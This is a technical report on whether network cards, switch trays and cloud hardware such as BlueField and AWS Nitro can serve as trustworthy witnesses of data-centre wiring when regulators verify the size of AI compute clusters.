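The switch chips in the 72-GPU racks can attest, but their measurements don't describe their links. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* defines 51 entries for the switch chip in a Vera Rubin rack. Of these, 32 are placeholders for future use, and the rest cover firmware, configuration, debug tokens and the chip's identity. None lists the active ports, the GPUs attached to them or the partitions. Four entries are hashes of firmware configuration, but they probably don't depend on how an operator has divided its rack,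 because NVIDIA publishes reference values for all four.

The switch tray is a better place for a witness. In the GB200 generation, each switch tray has two NVSwitch chips and a small computer with its own TPM. According to NVIDIA, the TPM can sign measurements of the boot loaders and some start-up settings. A program on this computer could list every NVLink port, the GPU connected to it and its partition, and have the TPM sign the list. As with a link agent on a DPU, the TPM's measurements would first have to also cover this program.

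The verifier would need a list from every switch chip in the rack. In the GB200 and GB300 racks, each GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each of 18 switch chips. An operator could divide the rack into two halves on 17 of these chips and leave the halves joined on the last. Each GPU could still send data to the other half at 50 GB/s, half the speed of its scale-out card. The 36 GPUs in one half could together send 1.8 TB/s.

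### Counting each rack as one group

Until such evidence exists, the verifier can assume the worst case, that all 72 GPUs in each rack are joined, whatever partitions the operator declares. Copper carries signals at these speeds only about three to five metres, according to nacicankaya, so a copper-linked domain cannot extend far beyond its rack. An inspector can confirm the rack's model, count its trays and look for NVLink cables that lead out of it. After these checks, the verifier uses the attachment statements only to find out which racks connect to each other.

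This places little burden on an honest operator if the rule allows groups larger than a rack. Under a limit of 128 accelerators per group, a rack of 72 GPUs complies even if NVLink joins them all, but two connected racks exceed the limit with 144. An operator who wants credit for smaller groups could remove the switch trays and let an inspector seal the empty slots, which is easier to check than a software setting.

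Under the same assumption, a TPU pod would count as a single group of over 9,000 chips, about 70 times the limit. Its operator would have to prove that it had divided the pod, and the network cards could not provide evidence of this. nacicankaya thinks a verifier without taps inside the pod would have to rely only on taps on the pod's storage traffic and external connections.

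## Isolation from the host and isolation from the operator

The fourth premise is that the prover cannot control what the card reports. NVIDIA designed BlueField to resist a tenant who controls the host, but in an inspection the prover is the operator, who administers the card.

Suppose someone wants the card in server 12 to report that it is plugged into leaf switch 9, when it is plugged into leaf switch 4. A tenant would have to break into the card from the host, during the rental and without touching the hardware. The operator can log in to the card and replace the link agent. If the verifier blocks that, the operator can reinstall the card's operating system, look for a bug, or take the card to a laboratory.

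### BlueField's operating modes

How well the card resists the host depends on its mode. NVIDIA documents three current modes.

| Mode | Arm cores on BlueField-3 | What sets the traffic rules | What the host's administrator can do to the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | Inactive | The host | Manage it like a ConnectX card, or switch it to DPU mode |
| DPU mode, also called embedded mode | Active | Software on the Arm cores | Update its firmware, use its RShim interface, or switch it to NIC mode |
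| Zero Trust mode, also called restricted mode | Active | Software on the Arm cores | Send and receive data, but not manage the card |

In DPU mode, the host depends on the Arm cores for its network connection. At startup, it has no network access until a virtual switch on the cores has loaded its rules. On InfiniBand, only the Arm cores can run the subnet manager and the discovery tools. Even so, NVIDIA classifies the host as trusted in this mode. By default, a host administrator can turn off the Arm cores with one command and a restart, which would also stop the link agent.

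RShim is a management interface between the host and the card. *A Comprehensive Study on Optimizing Systems with Data Processing Units* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes it on a BlueField-2 as a virtual Ethernet connection of about 10 MB/s for debugging, installation and basic management. RShim can also boot the card, which the card's separate management port cannot do. A tenant with full rights on the host could therefore try to install a different operating system on a card in ordinary DPU mode.

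Zero Trust mode can close these routes by stopping the host from using RShim, updating firmware, taking ownership of a port, reading hardware counters and using the tracer, a debugging function. The operator can set each restriction separately. NVIDIA's sample command for turning the mode on includes every restriction except the one on firmware updates, although the mode may block those anyway. A verifier should therefore ask which restrictions are active, not just whether the mode is on.

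The operator can turn Zero Trust on or off with one command on the card's Arm cores, but the host cannot. According to NVIDIA's documentation, there is no way to lock this option. The documentation contradicts itself on whether the card's management controller can also make the change. It cannot according to one table, but the instructions further down give the command for it.

Older research often uses a fourth mode, separated-host mode, which Sun and colleagues call the most common. In this mode, the card acts as another computer on the network beside the host. NVIDIA now calls the mode obsolete for DPUs and SuperNICs, but warns that it may still appear in some menus. A verifier should reject a card in this mode, because the host's traffic would no longer depend on software running on the card's Arm cores.

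### Checking the mode from outside

A fresh attachment statement from the link agent rules out NIC mode, because the agent can't run when the card's cores are inactive, but it doesn't distinguish Zero Trust from ordinary DPU mode. The card's management controller has a "Mode" field, but its only documented values are "DpuMode" and "NicMode", and the value it returns is unsigned.

NVIDIA does not say whether any of BlueField-3's eleven measurements covers the Zero Trust restrictions, though one of the four hashes of security configuration may. A verifier could find out by recording all eleven on a test card, turning Zero Trust off, restarting the card and comparing the new measurements with the old. If one of the hashes changes, the verifier can treat any later change in it as a reason to investigate. More directly, the link agent could read the restrictions and include them in each signed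 statement.

Changing the mode also requires a restart, so a signed count of restarts would tell the verifier when to check it again.

Zero Trust still matters when the operator is the adversary, because the operator often controls the host as well. If the verifier shuts the operator out of the Arm cores but leaves RShim open, the operator can try to get back in through the host.

### What the operator holds

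NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025) shows how much control remains with the operator in the strictest mode. It describes a cluster of four servers with one BlueField-3 each, which the operator manages over a separate network. The operator sets the same root password on all the cards' management controllers, then writes a configuration file that the deployment software applies to each card. This file does the following:

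- sets the mode to Zero Trust
- orders updates of the start-up firmware, the operating system and the NIC firmware
- sets start-up options for the card's Linux kernel
- changes settings in the NIC

The operator also chooses the web address the software image comes from. The operator could therefore put a link agent that makes false reports in that image and install it on every card by the normal procedure.

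The table lists the operator's powers, whether a verifier could detect their use, and what would remove them.

| What the operator holds | Could a verifier detect a change? | What would remove the power |
|---|---|---|
| Management port and password | Only from the effects, because the operator also controls the controller's log | An administrator account held by the verifier, with a limited account for the operator |
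| The card's operating system | Not yet. With start-up measurements in the TPM, a changed image would show, but a change made after start-up might not | An image that blocks logins and runs only programs the verifier has approved |
| Firmware version | Yes, from the firmware hashes | Rollback counters remove the option of going back to old versions |
| Boot keys | Not with NVIDIA's documented measurements, unless a configuration hash covers them | Only the verifier's key enrolled, and the list of keys locked |
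| Operating mode | NIC mode, yes. Zero Trust, perhaps | A lock that NVIDIA does not currently offer |
| Power and cables | Yes, as a restart or a missing reply, but not the reason for it | Nothing practical |
| The hardware itself | Only by inspection | Seals, cameras, or packaging that erases keys when someone opens it |

Of the items in this list, the card's existing attestation covers only the firmware well. That suits a cloud company, which wants to detect changes made by a tenant and doesn't need protection from its own administrators.

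### Dividing control between two parties

Boot keys can limit the operator without giving the verifier control of the whole card. BlueField's Arm cores start through UEFI, the standard start-up firmware in most servers. Its secure boot feature runs a boot loader only if an enrolled key has signed it. A machine's owner can normally enrol its own keys, and an operator with that right can sign an altered image and start it without breaking any protection.

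The verifier and the operator could instead divide the job.

1. During an inspection, the verifier enrols its own key as the only one for boot loaders, then locks the list of keys and the start-up menu.
2. The operator prepares a software image and submits it with the source code.
3. The verifier checks the image and signs it.
4. The operator installs the signed image over its own management network.

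Neither party can then change the software alone, because the operator lacks the key and the verifier lacks access to the network. The boot loader has to continue the checks through the kernel, the file system and the link agent. Otherwise, the operator could leave the signed boot loader in place and alter what it loads. The verifier would also need a way to revoke its approval of old images that turn out to be flawed.

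This arrangement has drawbacks for both sides. A DPU carries the operator's routing and storage software, so the verifier would have to review commercially sensitive code that has nothing to do with wiring. The operator could not install an urgent fix until the verifier had signed it. A cloud company might accept this for a few cards on the boundary of a declared group, but it would probably be less willing to accept it for every server in a hall.

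It would also leave the operator able to stop the card's attachment statements. According to NVIDIA, four interfaces can switch a card from DPU mode to NIC mode, and none can be locked: the card's operating system, its start-up menu, its management controller and the server's management controller. The approved image could remove the operating system's interface, and a password might protect the card's start-up menu and management controller, but the server's management controller is a computer separate from the card. An operator who used it to switch modes would stop the attachment statements while the card continued to carry traffic. The verifier therefore needs a rule agreed in advance, for example that a card that sends no statements for more than an hour counts as an unexplained link.

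An operator who can only silence a card has much less power than one who can make it report false information. An honest operator has little reason to silence cards often, so frequent silence would give the verifier grounds for an inspection.

### Physical access

A tenant normally never touches the card, but an operator can open the server, connect instruments to the circuit board and keep trying for months. Replacing the flash memory that holds the firmware would achieve little, because the altered firmware would have a different hash. Attacks on the chip are more serious. For example, an attacker can disturb the voltage at the right moment to make a processor skip a check, or try to read a secret from the silicon.

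Each BlueField has its own key, so an operator who extracts one card's key can impersonate only that card. In NVIDIA's largest B300 design, which has 128 servers, the operator would have to repeat the attack on each front-end card it wanted to impersonate. Theft of a signing key from NVIDIA's certificate authority would be far worse, because the thief could then create any number of cards that look genuine.

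Seals and cameras can show that someone has opened a server. They don't help if the operator tampered with the card before the first inspection, so the verifier would want to buy some cards itself or choose them at random from the operator's stock.

Sampling also limits how many cards an operator can alter with little risk of detection. Suppose the operator has tampered with 10 of 128 cards, and the verifier takes 20 at random to a laboratory. The chance that the sample contains none of the 10 is about 17%. With 40 cards in the sample, it falls to about 2%. This assumes that the laboratory recognises a tampered card, which isn't certain if the operator has only extracted a key and left the card working.

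Some hardware for storing banking keys has packaging that erases the keys when it detects an intrusion. A network card with similar packaging would be a better witness, but it would cost more, and a false alarm would disable a working server's network connection.

### Flaws in the cards

An operator who has lost its administrative access can still exploit a bug. NVIDIA's bulletins give some idea of how often one turns up.

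NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2023) describes a flaw that a "restricted host" could exploit, possibly gaining privileges. Restricted mode is also called Zero Trust mode, so the flaw apparently affected the mode meant to keep the host out. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2024) describes flaws in how ConnectX and BlueField firmware handles privileges. *CVE-2024-0106 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists denial of service, data tampering and limited disclosure of information as possible effects of the BlueField flaw.

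In 2025, two flaws affected the management interface. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* called the first the most dangerous of a set of flaws fixed across NVIDIA's network and AI products, and stack.watch's *NVIDIA Bluefield* recorded the second in October.

The flaws published in July 2026 are more serious. *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in the interface through which software sends commands to ConnectX and BlueField cards. An attacker with only a *virtual function*, the share of a card that a host can assign to a virtual machine, may be able to run code on the card itself. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) describes a second flaw of the same kind.

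Later that month, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in BlueField-3's VIRTIO-Net component, which presents a standard virtual network card to virtual machines. According to Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks*, a virtual machine user with few privileges could exploit it to run code. NVIDIA found the flaw itself, and there were no reports of attacks at the time. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates the fix to 28 July.

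The switches have flaws as well. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists a flaw in how Cumulus Linux, NVIDIA's operating system for Ethernet switches, processes LLDP frames. A switch would have to read those frames to sign its own attachment statements.

| Published | Affected part | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | ConnectX firmware | 8.9 out of 10, high |
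| September 2025 | BlueField management interface | High |
| October 2025 | Management interface | 6.7, medium |
| 1 July 2026 | Command interface of ConnectX and BlueField, two flaws | Both critical, one scored at 9.0 |
| July 2026 | VIRTIO-Net on BlueField-3 | 9.0, critical |
| August 2026 | LLDP processing in Cumulus Linux | High |

These scores measure the danger to an ordinary owner. The usual scoring system rates a flaw lower if it requires local access or high privileges, since most attackers have neither. An operator has both, so the medium rating of the October 2025 flaw may understate its importance to a verifier. The operator can also exploit any flaw that a tenant could, by starting a virtual machine on its own server.

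A verifier can reduce the risk by approving only images with few services. For example, an operator that rents out whole servers may not need VIRTIO-Net. The command interface is harder to avoid because it is part of how software uses the card.

### What patching does to the reference values

Every firmware update changes the hashes that the verifier compares. NVIDIA released three long-term-support versions of BlueField-3's firmware between October 2025 and February 2026. It also maintains several release lines at once, so AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists four fixed versions for the September 2025 flaw, one for each line. A verifier therefore needs a list of acceptable versions that changes every few months, with a cutoff date for each old version.

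Choosing the date when the verifier starts rejecting the old version is difficult. If it does so on the day of a bulletin, honest operators fail the check until they have restarted every server. If it waits 60 days, a dishonest operator can run firmware with a published flaw for that long and still pass. Server makers may add their own delay. NVIDIA published its bulletin on the October 2025 flaw on October 21, but Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026), with the fix for ConnectX cards in Dell servers, did not come out until March 2026.

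The verifier also can't assume that an accepted version has no known flaw. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) says the command-interface flaw affects versions before 46.3008 in BlueField's main release line. The long-term-support firmware of October 2025 was already numbered 32.47.1026, and the 47 seems to be the comparable number. NVIDIA may therefore have had a fix about nine months before it publicly described the flaw. During that time, a verifier would have had no particular reason to reject the older versions.

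The six measurements without reference values add more work. If an update changes all six on each of 128 cards, the verifier has to record 768 new values.

Updating the runtime firmware fixes the flaw and also creates a new L6 key. If an operator stole the old key through the flaw, that key becomes useless once the verifier stops accepting the old version.

NVIDIA announced that it would publish its bulletins on GitHub in machine-readable formats from 1 October 2026. A verifier could use these to update its list automatically, though someone would still have to choose the deadlines.

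### Two research designs

Two research designs would isolate parts of a smart NIC more strongly than BlueField does. One is S-NIC, which Zhou, Wilkening and colleagues presented in *SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC* (2024). They demonstrated attacks on existing cards in which one customer's program could read or alter another's data, and noted that these cards also don't protect programs from the data centre's management operating system, which runs on the card. S-NIC gives each program its own share of the card's memory, cache, accelerators and bus, and the hardware blocks the management system from accessing that share. In their evaluation, the extra hardware added modest overhead.

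S-NIC's isolation would protect a running link agent from the operator, which a DPU's TPM cannot do. An administrator of an S-NIC card could stop the agent but not change it. The agent would have to receive neighbour data directly from the port, because the management system could otherwise pass it false data. S-NIC is a design for new chips, so an operator cannot add it to a BlueField with an update.

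*TNIC* further reduces what the verifier has to trust. It points out that Intel's TDX, a protected mode for server processors, includes a whole Linux kernel, whose at least two million lines of code are hard to check. BlueField's link agent would also run on Linux and have the same problem. TNIC instead adds a small *attestation kernel* to the card's hardware, between the host's memory and the network. The researchers built it on a programmable chip (an FPGA) with a 100 Gb/s port.

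The preparation of the card resembles an inspection more than BlueField's does, because the cloud provider is untrusted.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip.
2. The designer of the system gives the cloud provider encrypted firmware to load. The chip decrypts it with the secret key.
3. The firmware loads a small controller program, creates a key pair for it, and signs the program's hash and public key with the secret key.
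4. The supplier of the hardware design sends a random number, checks the signed reply, and then sends the rest of the design and the secrets over an encrypted connection.

A verifier could take the supplier's place in step 4. The operator would then install the card without ever holding its keys or choosing its firmware.

Once the card is running, the attestation kernel adds a code to every outgoing message:

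*code = HMAC(session key, message + counter + card ID)*

Each message carries a counter that goes up by one each time and an HMAC, a keyed hash that only a holder of the key can compute. The receiving card recomputes the hash and checks that the counter has the next expected value, so the operator cannot forge, repeat, reorder or drop a message undetected. This would be useful for a continuous record of link changes, because a missing entry would leave a gap in the counter values.

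The researchers checked the design with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. In their model, any message that a card accepts came from a genuine TNIC card, and no card accepts the same message twice. The proof covers the protocol but not the physical circuits. In their tests, latency was three to five times lower than with software protected by the host's processor, and throughput was up to six times as high in four complete systems built on the card.

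TNIC's attestation kernel authenticates whatever the host sends. If the host writes "port 1 connects to leaf switch 9", the kernel gives the message a valid authentication code, and the receiver learns only which card sent it. To serve as a witness, the hardware would have to read the neighbour's frames itself and build the statement from them. The verifier would also need its own TNIC card to check the codes, because the keys are shared and anyone who has a key can forge messages.

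TNIC also assumes that the physical package, the supply chain and the manufacturer are trustworthy. Its adversary can take over the host and try to reprogram the card, but cannot open the chip. The proof does not cover an operator who can open the chip, or one who leaves the card alone and puts a relay on its cable.

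## AWS Nitro, a card designed and run by the cloud operator

An operator can log in to a BlueField card and replace the link agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, claims that none of its staff can log in to the servers that run its own cards, known as Nitro. But AWS designs these cards, writes their firmware and holds the keys behind their certificates. A regulator that used Nitro cards to inspect an AWS data centre would therefore be relying on a witness designed and run by AWS, the prover.

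### The cards and what they control

AWS rents out servers, mostly virtual ones, through its EC2 service, and each rented server is called an *instance*. According to AWS (2024), every instance launched since the beginning of 2018 has run on Nitro. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a server with two separate parts. The main board holds the host's processors and runs the customer's software. One or more Nitro cards, attached over PCIe, handle the server's communication with everything outside it.

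| Part | Job |
|---|---|
| Nitro Controller | The main card. Starts first, manages the firmware of the rest of the server, and takes commands from EC2's management systems |
| Nitro Card for VPC | Connects instances to the customer's virtual private network and encrypts their traffic |
| Nitro Card for EBS | Connects instances to storage elsewhere in the data centre |
| Nitro Card for local NVMe | Connects instances to drives inside the server |
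| Nitro Security Chip | Sits on the main board and blocks the host from changing firmware |
| Nitro Hypervisor | Divides the host into virtual machines. Customers who rent a whole server do without it |

When a server starts, the security chip holds the main processors in reset. The controller checks its own firmware against measurements in a TPM, which releases the keys for the next stage only if nothing has changed. If this check fails, AWS takes the server out of service. Otherwise, the controller checks the main board's firmware. The security chip lets the processors start only after that second check.

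This protects the cards well against a tenant, even one who rents the whole machine. Nitro also looks better than NVIDIA's designs on the third premise, that all outside traffic passes through attested cards. AWS says that Nitro cards mediate all access to the outside network, with or without the hypervisor. In a B300 server, by contrast, eight of the nine cards can't run a link agent. A verifier would still have to confirm AWS's general statement for each model of accelerator server, and that statement doesn't cover NVLink or NeuronLink. Rama (2024) reports that AWS planned to combine Nitro with NVIDIA's GB200 racks and to extend its encryption to GPUs and Trainium2.

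Recent VPC cards encrypt traffic between servers with compatible cards, and the keys exist unencrypted only in the cards' memory. A device that diverted this traffic could not read it. But the encryption runs from one server to another, so it provides no evidence about the switches in between.

### NCC Group's review

AWS says that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read an instance's memory. Staff who maintain a server can use only a limited set of commands, which AWS authenticates and logs. These limits prevent AWS engineers from debugging a rare fault on the server where it happens, so they have to reproduce it on separate hardware with the customer's help.

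In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review claims of this kind. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, examined seven. According to four of the claims, AWS employees cannot log in to a host, reach customers' content through management commands, read stored content, or read encrypted data on the network. Two more are that every use of the management commands requires authorisation and is logged. The last is that hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and that no employee can put code on a host directly.

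Redford and Kuan interviewed several Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read design documents. They read the internal documents on an AWS system and took no copies, and AWS had redacted parts of one. They concluded that the design fully supports all seven claims, but they did no practical testing and say they cannot confirm that the real system matches its design. The cards, their firmware and software, the hypervisor and physical security were all outside their scope. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori presents their conclusion as validation of statements about AWS's production servers, which goes further than the review did.

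The review therefore did not examine the devices that a verifier would have to trust. It also gives no assurance that AWS won't later change its policy, by choice or because someone forces it to, and a decision to mislead a regulator would be such a change.

The seventh claim covers a disloyal employee but not a disloyal company. An engineer acting alone cannot put altered firmware on a server. But if AWS's management approved that firmware, it would arrive through the authorised deployment service with a valid signature. Nitro cards can update while the server is running, with almost no effect on customers.

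AWS has since produced stronger evidence about one component. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes a part of the hypervisor for which AWS has a mathematical proof that virtual machines cannot read or modify each other's private data. The proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly, and it covers the core operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. The component is available on instances with Graviton5, AWS's latest processor. It does not affect what a network card reports about its cable. AWS plans to open the component's source code and proofs to outside reviewers, and a regulator would need the same access to the card firmware.

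### The fields of an attestation document

AWS offers two kinds of attestation. The older covers an *enclave*, an isolated virtual machine that a customer creates inside an instance. The newer, which AWS (2025) announced in September 2025, covers a whole instance and uses NitroTPM, a virtual TPM. The customer builds a software image, records its hash, starts an instance from the image and compares the instance's measurements with the recorded hash.

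AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* lists nine fields for the newer kind.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| module_id | Identifier of the hypervisor module that issued the document |
| timestamp | Time of creation, in milliseconds |
| digest | Hash function used for the measurements, SHA-384 |
| nitrotpm_pcrs | Values of the TPM's registers |
| certificate | Certificate for the key that signed the document |
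| cabundle | Certificates that link it to AWS's root |
| public_key (optional) | Key with which the recipient can encrypt a reply |
| user_data (optional) | Up to 1,024 bytes of the customer's choice |
| nonce (optional) | The verifier's random number |

None of these fields identifies a network card, a port or a switch, and neither do the registers. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* describes the registers as measurements of firmware, boot code, settings and software. The most useful for checking an image are registers 4 (the boot program), 7 (the policy on which boot programs may run) and 12 (the command line passed to the boot program). Registers 0 and 1 normally cover the earliest boot code, which AWS controls. AWS keeps both at constant values so that it can update this code without causing customers' checks to fail. A verifier therefore can't use them to detect a change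 to that code.

AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements in an enclave's document. They cover the enclave's image, kernel and application, the certificate that signed the image, and the parent instance's access role and ID. The ID is the nearest thing to a location in either kind of document, but it identifies a rented instance, which can keep its ID when the customer stops it and starts it again on another server. An enclave in debug mode reports only zeros, so a verifier should reject any document with those values.

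The hypervisor signs both kinds of document, and the certificates lead to a root key that AWS holds. The root certificate lasts 30 years, and AWS tells users to disable revocation list checks. Gonzalez explains in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves* that an enclave's own certificate expires after three hours. A thief would have little time to use a stolen signing key, but AWS can issue a new certificate at any time.

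### The topology interface

AWS does give customers some information about its network, through a separate service. AWS's *Amazon EC2 topology* says the service helps customers place work, such as machine learning, on instances that are close together. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 topology works*, the customer receives a list of three or four *network nodes* for each running instance, one per layer of the network, from the top layer down to the node that the instance connects to. Two instances with the same bottom node are closer together than two that share only the top node.

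The DescribeInstanceTopology response supplies roughly one of the seven fields in an attachment statement, the identity of the neighbour. It identifies the neighbour only by an ID that AWS has assigned to a node, with no key or serial number that an inspector could match to a switch. The response identifies an instance, where an attachment statement would identify a card, and it gives no port at either end. AWS's technical reference, *DescribeInstanceTopology*, lists no signature among the response elements and no request field for a random number.

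The customer's connection to AWS is encrypted and authenticated, so a regulator with an account would know that the response came from AWS, but could not prove this later to a court or a treaty body. To get around this, the regulator could approve a small program that runs in an attested instance and requests the topology. The program would put a hash of the response in the user_data field of the signed attestation document and the regulator's random number in the nonce field. The document would then show that the approved program had received this response. AWS would find it hard to deny having sent the response, though the response could still be false.

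### Two instances in AWS's sample

AWS's sample response includes two instances of a type with eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs each. Abbreviating the identifiers, both have the same list.

- Instance 1: NN1, NN2, NN4
- Instance 2: NN1, NN2, NN4

Suppose AWS has declared that the servers running these two instances are in separate groups with no fast link between them. A regulator rents both instances and receives this response. The shared bottom node is good evidence against the declaration, because AWS would have no reason to invent it.

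To hide the link, AWS could give instance 2 the list NN1, NN3, NN6, which belongs to a more distant instance in the same sample. The regulator would have no signature or port number to check. The two lists would still share NN1, so AWS would also have to change the top node to make the servers look fully separate.

The regulator can test the response by sending data between its two instances. If they exchange 100 Gb/s, four times the limit in the draft treaty, the declaration is false whatever the topology service reports. A slow result proves much less, because AWS's cards apply the network rules. AWS could limit the speed between these two instances and lift the limit when another customer rents the same servers.

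The response also leaves out most of the network. AWS's sample response omits the seventh node in its diagram, which has no running instances under it. Hundreds of other customers' servers could connect to NN4 without appearing in the regulator's response. AWS says each topology view is unique to one account, which probably means that the same node has different identifiers in different accounts. If so, customers couldn't combine their lists into one map.

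### Whether AWS can be its own witness

An operator who wants to impersonate a BlueField card has to extract its key or steal one from NVIDIA. AWS could impersonate a Nitro host without doing either, by certifying a key on an ordinary computer and having that computer sign with it. If AWS added attachment statements to Nitro, it could forge those in the same way. A valid signature would therefore show the regulator only that AWS stands behind the statement, which a signed letter would also show.

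AWS can cite an outside review of its claims, but the review is weak evidence about wiring, because NCC did not review the cards and the claims it did review concern customers' data. AWS (2026) told a conference on confidential computing that claims without assurance are "veneer security", and listed the NCC review and its technical papers as assurance.

Published hashes don't help much either. Customers can compute and publish the hash of their own software image for a verifier to check, but neither kind of attestation document contains a hash of the Nitro cards' firmware, so there is nothing to compare with a published hash.

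A better argument for trusting AWS is the number of people and servers that a lie would involve. Redford and Kuan found that Nitro's design forbids giving a single host its own patches or software version. To install firmware that misreports wiring, AWS would therefore have to put it on many servers or break its own rule. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* says that several people must review and approve each change, so more than one engineer would have to keep quiet. AWS also has a lot to lose, because customers might stop trusting what it signs for them if they learned that it had signed false statements for a regulator.

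This makes crude deception hard, but careful deception would be easier. AWS could run the same firmware everywhere and have it return false answers only on a short list of servers. Other customers would see nothing wrong, since their own data would be safe. The topology service is even easier to falsify, because it already gives each account its own view, so AWS could change only the regulator's.

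AWS's legal liability for false statements depends on who the verifier is. Its customer agreement commits it to designing its systems to prevent staff from accessing customers' data without authorisation, but that promise isn't made to regulators and doesn't cover how servers are wired. A domestic regulator could make false statements an offence, question employees under oath and seize records, and a signed false statement would then be useful evidence in court. A foreign government has few of these powers. It would also have to consider that the US government might have ordered the deception, in which case AWS would have little to fear from US courts.

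A Nitro statement about AWS's own network therefore gives a regulator about as much assurance as any other formal declaration by AWS, although the regulator could request a new one every day. A Nitro statement gives much more assurance when the prover is a customer of AWS, such as an AI developer that rents its cluster, because the developer cannot alter the cards and AWS is then a third party, much as NVIDIA is for an operator with BlueField cards. AWS would still have some interest in pleasing a large customer. The regulator would also need to get the information directly from AWS, because a developer could disclose one AWS account and hide a second.

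### What AWS would have to add

The easiest addition is the attachment statement. AWS already has enough data about its network to run the topology service. Its cards would have to read the neighbour's identity from the cable, add the verifier's random number and sign the result with a key unique to each card. AWS's switches would have to sign matching statements. AWS's *Passive communications design* describes components that wait for commands and don't initiate communication. A card that answers a verifier's request fits this design, and it could keep a log of link changes for the verifier to collect later.

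The regulator would then need to know what firmware signs these statements. AWS would have to measure the card firmware, publish a hash of every version and let reviewers compile the source code to confirm the hash. An append-only public log would stop AWS from using a version briefly and later denying that it existed. The regulator would also want time to review each update before AWS installs it, except for urgent fixes. AWS would probably resist this delay because it values patching its servers quickly.

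A card's identity is harder to establish, because AWS can certify any key it chooses. The regulator could require each card to create a new key during an inspection and certify that key itself. AWS could then no longer add simulated cards to the list from its offices. The regulator would also have to take randomly chosen cards to a laboratory, since a company that designs its own chip could build in a second way to use the key. Nitro hardware already leaves AWS's buildings. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* notes that the company installs Nitro-based servers at customers' sites under the name Outposts.

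Finally, the regulator would need a list of every server and switch port in the declared halls, including those that other customers rent. No customer account can provide that list, so AWS would have to supply it, and inspectors would have to check it by walking through the halls.

### Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft also move networking and storage from the host to cards that they run themselves. Google developed one of its cards with Intel, and Microsoft announced its own DPU, Azure Boost, in 2024. Both companies would face the same objection as AWS if they used these cards as witnesses in their own data centres. An outside partner such as Intel could in principle certify a card's key independently, but the operator would still choose the software. Google and Microsoft have also worked with AMD and NVIDIA on Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust inside a chip. A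 regulator could read that design but would still need laboratory tests to confirm that a given chip follows it.

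## Proposals that rely on network cards, and the case for separate taps

AWS designs and runs its own cards, so a regulator might prefer evidence from a device that both sides can inspect. Governance researchers have proposed several such devices. Some would replace or reprogram the server's network card, and others would sit on a cable outside the server.

Almost all of the proposals that rely on network cards would use them to record or limit the data on a link. None of the proposals below has a card sign a statement of which port its cable leads to, though such a proposal may exist elsewhere. Recording traffic and signing such statements need very different hardware. A 400 Gb/s link can carry 50 GB a second, and a witness that records traffic has to process all of it or a fair sample. A signed statement of where a cable leads takes a few hundred bytes, and the wiring it describes changes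 only when someone moves a cable. However, a map of cables doesn't show what the accelerators computed.

### A verification processor inside the card

Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe one plan, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in *Part II* of a report for the British research agency ARIA. A *Guarantee Processor* monitors the accelerator and checks its use against agreed rules, and a *Secure Enclosure* protects the hardware from physical tampering. The design would be open source. The processor would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it, whereas on a BlueField card the operator chooses the software.

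To get the accelerator's data, the processor could read the accelerator's memory from a spare PCIe slot, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might fake the replies, which pass through several other components. For stronger guarantees, they propose an *interlock*, in which the processor sits directly in the data path and the verifier doesn't have to trust the accelerator. They think modifying the NIC is a promising way to build one, and that a third party might be able to do it without help from the accelerator's manufacturer.

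An interlock could make the cable map less important. Petrie and Aarne require flexHEG devices to encrypt and authenticate the messages they send each other. Suppose the verifier approves 128 cards and each holds keys only for the others. The operator can then plug the cards' cables in anywhere, because a card outside the group can't decrypt the group's messages. The verifier would know the size of the group from the list of keys. This works only if every link out of the servers passes through such a card, and NVLink connections bypass the cards.

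A third party can fit a replacement card to existing servers, but an operator may find the card easier to separate from the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the enclosure could prevent this. To verify past use, the enclosure only has to show signs of tampering. For a promise about future use, it would have to permanently disable the accelerator when tampered with, because an operator who has decided to break the agreement openly won't mind leaving signs.

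Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. Building the processor into the accelerators would take too long. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering for frontier AI. Retrofitting would be faster, but in 2025 the processor and the enclosure were still proposed research projects, and 2027 is now less than three months away.

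### A witness for a declared training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a narrower use for a network witness. Their protocol has four steps for proving, without revealing the model, that a training run followed a declared procedure.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to a training specification, a dataset and the model's initial weights.
2. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step, and the developer publishes those hashes too.
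3. A network witness separately hashes the data that the servers exchange.
4. The auditor picks a step at random. The developer reruns it and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the results match the published hashes and the witness's record but reveals nothing else about them.

Without step 3, all the evidence would come from the developer, who could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

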